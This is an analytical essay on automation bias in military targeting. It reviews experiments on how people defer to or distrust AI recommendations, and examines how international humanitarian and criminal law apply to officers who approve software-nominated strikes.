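Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 people from a university through a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

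The participants did not know that the robot's recommendations were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still reversed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time when the disagreement came from a plain machine that displayed its recommendation in a text box.

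Carelessness alone doesn't explain why these people deferred to the robot. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, couldn't look at the symbol again and never learned who had been right. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody received advice from a human, so the experiment can't show that they deferred more to a machine than they would have to a colleague. The nearest military equivalent is an officer who sees a name and a score and can't look further. The result applies much less well to a headquarters where an analyst can open the file and a lawyer can ask what is in it. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

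*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared human and machine advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aeroplane's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

People who knew a little about AI had a 25 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could conceivably make officers more trusting of AI than no course at all.

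The study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these percentages measure reliance, not error. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. The task resembles an air-defence operator's work more than a target board's, because a target board has to judge membership of an armed group, which isn't visible in the way a wing shape is.

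### Cadets and military personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

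The cadets were also more discriminating. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a human or a machine hardly mattered to them. Training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right during practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who barely did better than guessing. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

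The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that distrust was far more common than deference. That conclusion is doubtful. The cadets' figure represents 229 rejections in 516 trials, but the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so only about 258 of those trials should have had correct advice. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who had already given the right answer could not be counted as following correct advice. Practice scores suggest that most cadets were in this position. The much lower rate of following wrong advice is a more reliable finding, though the same definition leaves out cadets who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

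One encouraging finding for a targeting staff from the West Point test is that people who can check an answer quickly often do. But the participants were cadets rather than officers, and they worked alone on a question with a visible answer. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

Most experiments introduce participants to the machine minutes before the test. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot, 48.8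 per cent changed their answer, compared with 47.6 per cent of those with a human.

With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. Still, the result suggests that not every change of mind should be blamed on automation. The adviser then recommended the opposite, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their minds did so again. No army would put this choice to a target board, and a legal adviser would have objected to the first recommendation at once. The experiment is better evidence of how easily advice can sway a moral judgement than of whether anyone would notice an electrician listed by mistake.

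*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger experiment, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a decision-support system that the military uses for targeting (Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

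This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to whatever a computer proposes. It doesn't show that they review its proposals well, because the comparison is between two sources of advice. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the strikes an analyst proposes and 70 per cent of those the software proposes. They trust the software less, but they could still be approving nearly all of its mistakes. Similarly, the extra information raised approval of the software's strikes to the level for human advice, which is an improvement only if those strikes deserved approval. However, *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

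The finding can also be reconciled with the accounts of Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's names almost automatically, though the two seem to contradict each other. Those officers described orders and pressure from above that participants in an experiment don't face, and participants also know that researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues make a distinction that matters for accountability. If procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the senior people who decided on the procedures, not from a bias in the operator. An experiment that tests only individuals would not detect this kind of error.

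### Experts with the evidence in front of them

An experiment in medicine tested whether fully qualified staff resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

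| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists had the image in front of them the whole time. They also deferred far more than the West Point cadets did, probably because reading a mammogram takes difficult judgement, whereas the cadets could match a tail against a guide. Deciding from a man's messages whether he is a fighter is more like reading a mammogram. However, targeting staff, unlike a radiologist reading alone, have colleagues and lawyers who may catch the error.

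Fingerprint examiners work with something very like a computer-generated target list. A database search ranks prints by their resemblance to one from a crime scene, and the examiners decide whether any of them matches. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which researchers shuffled the list before the examiners saw it. The examiners spent more time on whichever print the software appeared to have ranked highest. A ranking can thus steer experts' attention even when it carries no information. On a target list, the names near the bottom might get the least scrutiny, although the software was least sure about them.

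### When distrust is the mistake

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Deferring to the system would have prevented the deaths.

Other experiments have found the same reluctance in calmer settings. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security advice when it came from an AI, though those with more security expertise were more inclined to agree with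 it.

Deference is therefore not always an error, and the arithmetic shows when it pays. Suppose a person judges 1,000 cases and gets 72 per cent right, like Holbrook's first group, and software gets 90 per cent right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 648 cases, only the software is right in 252, only the person is right in 72, and both are wrong in 28. What the person does when they disagree decides the result:

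| What the person does about a disagreement | Cases right out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Always keeps their own answer | 720 |
| Follows the software half the time, at random | 810 |
| Always follows the software | 900 |
| Follows it in 90% of the cases where it is right and overrules it in 75% of those where it is wrong | 929 |

The person and the software together do better than either alone only in the last row, where the person can often tell which of them is wrong. To do so, the person needs evidence the software didn't have, such as a view of the queue outside the bakery. Overruling the software on a vague feeling gives worse results than following it. The table also gives all mistakes equal weight, although in targeting a mistaken strike can't be undone, while an officer who wrongly spares a building can usually reconsider it the next day.

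Such gains aren't automatic. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. Participants relied on the software to a reasonable degree, but they did no better with it than without it at times of day when they were alert. With the software, their detection did not worsen with fatigue, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Headquarters staff on their third night of strikes could become overconfident in the same way, and a second reviewer who has been awake just as long may not correct the problem.

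### Approval is not deference

Opinion surveys can't fill the gaps in this evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI and found the least support for fully autonomous lethal force. These results can help a government judge what voters will tolerate, but they don't show how a person responds to a nominated target. Someone's opinion of targeting software need not determine whether they follow it or check every entry. At West Point, Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between participants' attitudes to AI and whether they followed its wrong advice.

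### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A missile hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and another hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

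British investigators found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. American reviewers of the Patriot's performance also said that its operators had been trained to trust its software. This training was reasonable for crews expecting volleys of ballistic missiles, when a slow response could be fatal, but much less suitable when many friendly aircraft were overhead.

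Reviewers of a planned strike on a house have far more time than a Patriot crew, and they can consult analysts and lawyers, which a crew can't do in a minute. The two cases are more alike when a target appears suddenly, as when a phone signal reaches an address and the aircraft is already overhead. The Patriot crews trusted the machine partly because their army had trained them to. This part of the case carries over most directly, since an army can also train analysts who have hours to decide to trust a machine.

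## What the law requires of the person who approves an attack

An officer whose army has trained them to trust a targeting system still has a legal duty to check the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out that duty in most detail. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it
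- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from the attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate

A separate paragraph requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify who must act, so it also applies to a pilot who sees children outside the electrician's building.

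The words "plan or decide" cover the approving commander and clearly also cover the staff who choose the bomb and the time of the strike. The officer who sets the threshold for a computer-generated target list does not decide on any particular attack, but setting the threshold determines who is listed, and that seems to count as planning. "Attack" is also open to interpretation, and Moyes feared that armies would stretch it to cover many strikes at once.

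Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that this duty may extend to checking the data behind a targeting system before and during its use, although how it applies to such systems remains unsettled. The engineers who choose the training examples, or decide that 90 per cent accuracy is good enough, make decisions with legal consequences. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) that international law does not account for these engineers' role.

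### Israel and the United States

Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol, but both are bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that both countries accept the Protocol's definition of a military objective as custom. He also treats the duty to take feasible steps to verify a target as customary. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks this duty is probably customary both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. The ban on excessive civilian harm is customary too. An Israeli or American commander therefore has much the same basic duties as one whose country has ratified the Protocol.

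The main uncertainty is whether all states must presume civilian status when there is doubt. Article 50 of the Protocol requires that a person be considered a civilian "in case of doubt", and Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, finds no clearly established customary rule on this point, so it is less certain that the presumption binds states outside the treaty, though their own orders may impose it.

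Where the presumption of civilian status applies, staff need evidence that the electrician is a lawful target. They can't keep him on the list just because no one has proved that he is a civilian. If they still have real doubt after checking, they must not attack him.

### What "feasible" means

Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. An army can therefore argue that a particular check on a target is not feasible because it would delay an operation, tie up analysts, expose soldiers to danger or let real targets escape. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians applies however much sparing them would hinder the army.

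Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower calculation would halve the number of civilians on a list of 1,000 names. It would remove 100 civilians if the list contained 200, but only 5 if it contained 10. An army might have to accept the delay in the first case even if it could reasonably refuse it in the second. The army cannot make this comparison without knowing how often its software is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution.

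This reading is fairly generous to the attacker. A stricter reader could argue that "everything feasible" means everything the army can practically do, and that a check does not become impracticable because it takes a lot of resources. Even on Wolf's reading, using a method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if it produces an extremely high share of wrong targets and reviewers don't correct this. An indiscriminate attack is unlawful no matter how great the military disadvantage of avoiding it.

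### The reasonable commander

Commanders have to make these judgements with incomplete information. The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same position. Andersin traces this standard to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes from the conflicts of the 1990s. In 2000, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and concluded that military advantage must be weighed against civilian harm as a "reasonable military commander" would weigh them.

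The tribunal's judges adopted a test similar to the committee's in their 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The committee's report and the judgment both used the test to assess proportionality, but lawyers now apply the reasonable-commander standard to targeting decisions more generally.

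The test is based on the information available when the commander approved the attack, not on what emerged later. If careful staff had good evidence that a house was a command post, finding a family in the rubble doesn't by itself prove that the commander broke the law. Even if the commander did break the law, that would not automatically be a crime.

The test does not protect a commander who avoided learning the facts. Wolf quotes another passage from the 2000 report, which says commanders must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. If a commander receives only names because nobody arranged for the evidence to come with them, that omission is also open to question.

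Reasonable people can also disagree widely about how much loss of civilian life is acceptable. Andersin cites a 2020 study in which academic and military experts could not agree on a maximum. The standard is therefore more useful for ruling out extreme decisions than for choosing between two defensible ones.

### Verifying a recommended target

Wolf divides the use of a system like Lavender into stages and argues that attackers must do everything feasible at each one, because carelessness at one stage can undo careful work at another. For example, staff might correctly establish that a factory is a military objective, then order the pilots to fly so high that they bomb a similar civilian factory instead. The same problem arose in the Belgrade embassy bombing, where the intended target was lawful but the bombs hit the embassy.

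The first stage is legal qualification, deciding what kinds of people or objects the army may attack. Wolf finds no sign that Lavender played a substantial part in this, so humans probably decided that members of an armed group were lawful targets. Verification at this stage means checking that the category is legally correct. If an army's category is "everyone who works for the group", it may include clerks and ambulance drivers, and software that applies it perfectly will still nominate civilians as targets.

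Suppose the electrician is not a member of the group but once repaired the lights in a house where his cousin's unit met. He would have lost his protection from attack during the repair only if that work counted as direct participation in hostilities. Under influential but disputed guidance from the ICRC, an act counts only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is connected to the fighting on behalf of one side. Repairing lights would probably fail the second condition. A score based on his contacts doesn't show whether any of the three was met.

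The next stage, classification, is deciding whether a particular person belongs to the category. Soldiers can sometimes directly observe what makes someone a target, such as carrying ammunition for the enemy. Otherwise they have to rely on proxies, which are signs that tend to go with being a target but don't make someone a target. A uniform is usually a very good proxy. The electrician's changes of phone are a much weaker one, though Wolf accepts that several weak proxies together can be fairly strong evidence.

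Verification starts before the software scores anyone. It includes choosing the proxies, measuring how many civilians they flag and setting the threshold, so the threshold is a legal precaution as well as a technical setting. Once the software has produced a result, a reviewer can ask whether it looks right or apply a test that the software has not used. The Israeli officers applied such a test when they checked that a target was male. The law would require a better test, such as having someone read the electrician's messages, if one was available and feasible.

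The last stage is identification and location, which means confirming that the person at a particular address is the person on the list. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform classifies and locates them at the same moment. With a target list, these are separate steps, and each adds errors. If 90 per cent of the people listed are fighters and 90 per cent of the location alerts find the right person, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, 81 per cent of strikes will be aimed at a fighter who is there.

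The electrician's sister may have his phone, so verification here means finding evidence of who is holding it. Waiting to strike until a target is at home also raises an issue under Article 57, because striking there can increase the harm to other people. Even if the alert is accurate, the attacker still has to consider whether a strike somewhere else would endanger fewer bystanders.

### Relying on the recommendation

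Schmitt makes the best case for relying on these systems. Software can search more information than analysts, update it faster and bring together facts they might have missed. That should make mistakes less likely, and Schmitt considers it at least arguable that an army would sometimes breach its duty of precaution by not using such a system. Andersin reports a similar argument about facial recognition, though a match shows only who someone is, not whether the army may attack them.

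In Schmitt's view, the law requires reasonable grounds to believe that a target is lawful, and the effort this takes depends on the target. Officers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but they need to do far more work to verify a suspected fighter who is not currently fighting. He also thinks that critics took the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's results out of context, because reviewing its output is only one step in a longer process.

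That defence holds only if the later steps are actually carried out. Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used the systems and relied on media reports, the military's explanations and discussions with targeting experts. Schmitt called reports that some analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling". If the officers who spoke to Abraham described their work accurately, Schmitt's argument does not justify what they did.

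Critics of relying on computer-generated target lists argue that a probability score can't replace a legal judgement. Andersin points out that software can find correlations, but deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities means assessing what they did and intended in a particular situation. Assaad and Dorsey argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use. They consider models ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can examine how those models reason.

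Critics are right that a computer-generated score is not a legal judgement, but every such judgement depends on uncertain facts. Commanders act on informants' reports, which can be wrong, and in many cases nobody has measured how often. A score from a well-tested system can reasonably count as evidence that an electrician on the list belongs to an armed group. The score can't establish whether his role makes him a lawful target, or whether he has since been badly wounded and can no longer fight.

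The two sides partly agree. According to Schmitt, the Israeli military itself says that a suggestion from Gospel is not a sufficient basis for treating an object as a lawful target. They still disagree about how much checking a good score can replace. An intelligence officer who relies on an informant would normally want to know how the informant learned something and whether earlier reports were correct. The equivalent for software is a recent test under the conditions in which the army uses it. Without such a test, comparing the software to a trusted source assumes a reliability that hasn't been shown.

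### Proportionality and numbers

Software may also estimate how many civilians an attack will kill. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that such tools could reduce proportionality to a calculation and replace the legal and ethical judgement that the rule requires. Dorsey describes turning judgements about war into numbers as an older habit, with the former American cut-off value for civilian casualties as one example, and argues that the speed and scale of AI make the habit more dangerous.

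Suppose an army sets a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, and staff expect two strikes to kill 10 civilians each. The first would stop a commander who is about to launch rockets at a city, while the second would kill a new recruit with no current task. Both are within the limit, but even if the estimates are accurate, the harm in the second could easily be excessive, because the limit doesn't account for the military advantage expected from each strike. Andersin also concludes that a number fixed in advance cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate.

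Dorsey's argument is less persuasive as a reason to distrust numbers altogether. A commander who refused to look at a casualty estimate would know less about the likely harm and would be harder to hold to account afterwards. Vestner notes that computer-based estimates are already widely used and predicts that armies using AI will also quantify military advantage and excessiveness. This could make decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to choose how many civilian lives a given advantage is worth, and the software would then apply that choice to every strike. A fixed limit does less damage if exceeding it stops an attack or sends it to a more senior officer, and if staying below it never counts as approval.

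### Choosing speed and then running out of time

According to Klonowska's survey of expert opinion, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey hold that officers cannot take the required precautions if they have no time to look deeply into a target, whether or not they use AI. A stronger claim is that attackers who choose a fast method can never use lack of time as an excuse. Schmitt says that the pace of a battle affects how much checking is reasonable. A good reason for the stronger claim is that if this included any pace the attacker chose, an army could reduce its own legal duties by working faster.

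Wolf's stages give the claim some support, because the choice of method is one of the points at which an attacker must do everything feasible. But Wolf also treats the choice between a fast method and a slow one as a question of feasibility, so an attacker may consider the military value of speed. A fast method is not necessarily less accurate. If software finds a launcher that is about to fire, a commander can fairly say there was no time to wait for a second source.

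Suppose a slow method produces 100 names a day, 2 of them wrong, and a fast one produces 1,000, with 100 wrong. Each day the fast method finds 802 more fighters but also puts 98 more civilians on the list. Article 57 sets no ratio for weighing one against the other. But the army may also be able to produce the list quickly and review it slowly, with more staff or fewer strikes a day. A commander who never considered this would find it hard to argue that they had done everything feasible.

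Nothing about the electrician is urgent. If a reviewer has only 20 seconds for him because the headquarters wants 1,000 strikes that day, the shortage of time comes from an earlier decision, and a lawyer should ask whether that decision was reasonable. When his phone reaches an address, the crew may have only a few minutes. That can excuse failing to check something that couldn't be checked sooner, such as who had just entered the building, but it can't excuse failing to check whether he was a fighter, which staff had weeks to do. The claim is therefore too broad, but a narrower version follows from Wolf's reading of Article 57. Attackers can plead lack of time only for checks they could not reasonably have made earlier, and they have to be able to justify the pace they chose.

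### How certain, and how well informed

The Protocol does not specify how certain an attacker has to be. It can't require absolute certainty, since hardly any attack would then be lawful. Vestner expects armies that use AI to express doubt as a percentage, which may vary with the situation, and gives 80 per cent certainty as an example. Vestner argues that the required certainty could not be below 50 per cent, because the target would then be more likely civilian than military.

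The choice of figure makes a large difference. The table applies three possible standards to the invented lists from the earlier examples. It treats every name on a list as equally likely to be right, although individual scores would differ in practice.

| List | Chance that a name is right | More than 50% required | At least 80% required | At least 95% required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold | 39% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
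| Middle threshold | 65% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| High threshold | 93% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Middle threshold, then checked with independent informants | 94% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A standard just above 50 per cent would be very permissive. An army that attacked 1,000 people, each with a 51 per cent chance of being a fighter, could expect 490 of them to be civilians. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats people as civilians in case of doubt. A stated percentage would at least give critics something definite to challenge, since commanders can all claim "reasonable grounds" while accepting very different risks of error.

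The law also does not settle how well a commander must understand the software. Klonowska notes that the law does not explicitly require a system to be explainable. Andersin finds no rule on what technical training commanders need, whether they must know a system's error rates, or how long they must spend reviewing a recommendation. Andersin thinks users should know what information produced a target and take enough time to check it, even if this slows the attack.

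It would be hard to argue that the existing rules require a commander to understand how the software works. It is easier to argue that a commander must know how far to trust it, because nobody can make reasonable use of a score without some idea of how often such scores are wrong. The law is harder to apply when an engineer had the error rate on file but the commander never received it. The Galić test refers to information "available" to the attacker, and lawyers could argue over whether that includes a figure the commander could have obtained by asking.

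## Who can be held responsible when an approved strike is wrong

A commander who never asked how often the list was wrong may have broken the rule on precautions without committing a crime. Just Security's analysis of the 2026 strike on the Minab school treats whether a strike was lawful, unlawful or criminal as separate questions, with a distinct standard for individual criminal responsibility.

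Suppose software marks a house on the edge of a town as an armed group's command post because the phones of several known fighters stop there most mornings. An analyst passes the nomination on without opening the phone records. A colonel reads a one-page brief for 90 seconds, asks nothing and approves the strike, which kills a family of six who had nothing to do with the group. The phones stopped there because the house is next to a bus stop. In earlier tests, one in five houses on such lists had been listed wrongly, and the test report was on file at headquarters.

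### What the colonel intended and knew

The usual starting point is the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but the court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has joined. In practice, an American colonel would be tried in a US court under US law.

The closest war crime in the Rome Statute is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend an act if they mean to do it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know a circumstance, such as that the people in a house are civilians, if they are aware of it.

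The colonel meant to order the strike and kill whoever was inside, but she did not know they were civilians. Article 32 makes a mistake of fact a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime, as hers does. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, think the issue in such cases is whether relying on faulty AI-generated intelligence was a reasonable mistake. But Article 32 does not mention reasonableness, so an honest but careless mistake is also a defence. The more careless the mistake, though, the harder it may be to convince a court that it was honest.

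The colonel's fault was approving the strike without checking. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo 2022) points out that neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes failing to take precautions itself a crime. Bo also discusses whether a failure to act can count as committing an unlawful attack. Under many national laws it can if the person had a duty to act, but the Rome Statute is unclear because its drafters deleted a provision on omissions. This question matters most for someone who only supervises an autonomous weapon. The colonel gave an order, so a prosecutor can point to an act and lacks only proof of a guilty state of mind.

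A prosecutor might have more success if the colonel had approved every house on the list without caring who was inside. According to Bo, neither treaty has a specific war crime for attacks that strike fighters and civilians without distinction. Judges have instead treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, including in the Galić case and in the ICC's case against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Bo finds this awkward because someone who attacks indiscriminately usually risks civilians' lives without intending to kill them.

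### Recklessness and deliberate ignorance

Suppose a colonel knows from a test report that there is a one-in-five chance that a house is the wrong target, and she approves the strike anyway. Lawyers call this recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

Additional Protocol I punishes certain attacks committed "wilfully", which Bo notes interpreters have taken to include recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness, so a colonel who acted recklessly could be guilty in a national court that applies the Protocol's standard but not at the ICC. Scholars disagree about whether the Statute covers dolus eventualis, a civil-law concept in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) argues that the Minab attack may still have been criminal if it resulted from recklessness.

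A prosecutor could try to use the number of strikes to show that the colonel knew there would be errors, not just a risk of them. If she approved 30 such houses in a week and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all 30 were right would be 0.8 to the power of 30, or about 1 in 800. She could expect six to be wrong and be practically certain that at least one was. But a court would ask what she knew about the house that was hit, and for that house the risk of error was still one in five. Treating statistical certainty as intent would also mean that any general in a long war intends to kill civilians, since some strikes will kill them by mistake however careful the staff are. The number of strikes is better evidence of recklessness, since it shows that the colonel had 30 opportunities to ask for the phone records.

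Wilful blindness is harder to classify. Suppose the colonel had a second report on her desk, headed "Family seen at this address", and left it unread so that she could sign. Many common-law systems treat someone who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it as if they knew it. Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness and does not mention deliberate ignorance. A prosecutor could argue that she avoided the report because she already knew what it contained. If she only suspected, the case is close to recklessness.

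The table shows the likely results for the charge of attacking civilians. National laws vary, and judges could disagree about the middle rows.

| What the colonel knew | Under the Rome Statute | Where recklessness is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only civilians lived there | Guilty | Guilty |
| She suspected it and avoided the report | Disputed | Probably guilty |
| One in five such houses was wrong, and she could have checked | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
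| Nothing beyond the brief, which she believed | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Lowering the standard would not help in the last row. Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), favours an interpretation that would cover people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But the paper concludes that even this would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because working with the machine changes what people perceive. People can't consciously accept a risk they haven't noticed, and the colonel may not have noticed any if the brief gave her a confident label and no error rate.

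### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control. Three conditions have to be met:

- the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime
- the commander knew that they were committing or about to commit it, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known"
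- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make a commander responsible for crimes by subordinates that she "should have known" about. This standard is close to negligence, so it can be enough that a commander doing the job properly would have found out about the crime. But Article 28 does not make a colonel guilty merely because she should have known that a family lived in the house. If the analyst also made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent.

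The result changes if the analyst saw drone video of children in the yard, and so knew that civilians lived there, but passed the house on anyway because his section was short of targets. The Statute also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one, so prosecutors could argue that he used the colonel to carry out the attack. If she commanded his section and had received two complaints that it invented its checks, she arguably should have known what it was doing and could be liable for his crime despite her honest belief about the house.

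Effective control means the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists signs of it that ICC trial judges used in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader later acquitted on appeal. They include the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or remove people, and to send forces into the field and withdraw them. The colonel may have none of these powers over an analyst who works for a separate intelligence agency. In that case the analyst's own chief is the more likely defendant. Prosecutors don't always need the analyst's name, because the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Naser Orić that showing the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control can be enough.

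Civilian superiors, such as the head of a civilian agency, face a more lenient standard. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and only for activities within their responsibility and control.

An analyst who was told to skip the phone records may plead that he was following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows this defence to a war crime only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The defence might cover an order to save time by trusting the list, but it would not cover an order to nominate a house that everyone could see was full of children.

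### Why software is not a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to have the software designed and tested properly, and the duty to prevent crimes would become a duty to monitor and override it. Any discipline would apply to the people behind the software. Commanders would be liable if they should have known that the software would produce unlawful attacks, which would give them a strong reason to ask for its error rate.

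Spadaro rejects the analogy between autonomous weapons and subordinates because command responsibility depends on a relationship between people. A commander can replace or switch off a machine, but that is true of any weapon and doesn't make it a subordinate. Soldiers, unlike machines, have common sense and can fear punishment. A commander can't punish a machine or hand it over to a prosecutor, and so couldn't carry out two of the duties that define effective control. A machine also can't have a guilty mind, so there is no complete crime for the commander to answer for. These objections apply even more clearly to software that only recommends targets.

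Spadaro has the better reading of the law as it stands. Article 28 refers to "crimes" and "forces", and Article 22 of the same Statute requires judges to define crimes strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Scharf and Bazzy say their proposal needs no new treaty, only flexibility from judges, but Article 22 leaves ICC judges little room for that.

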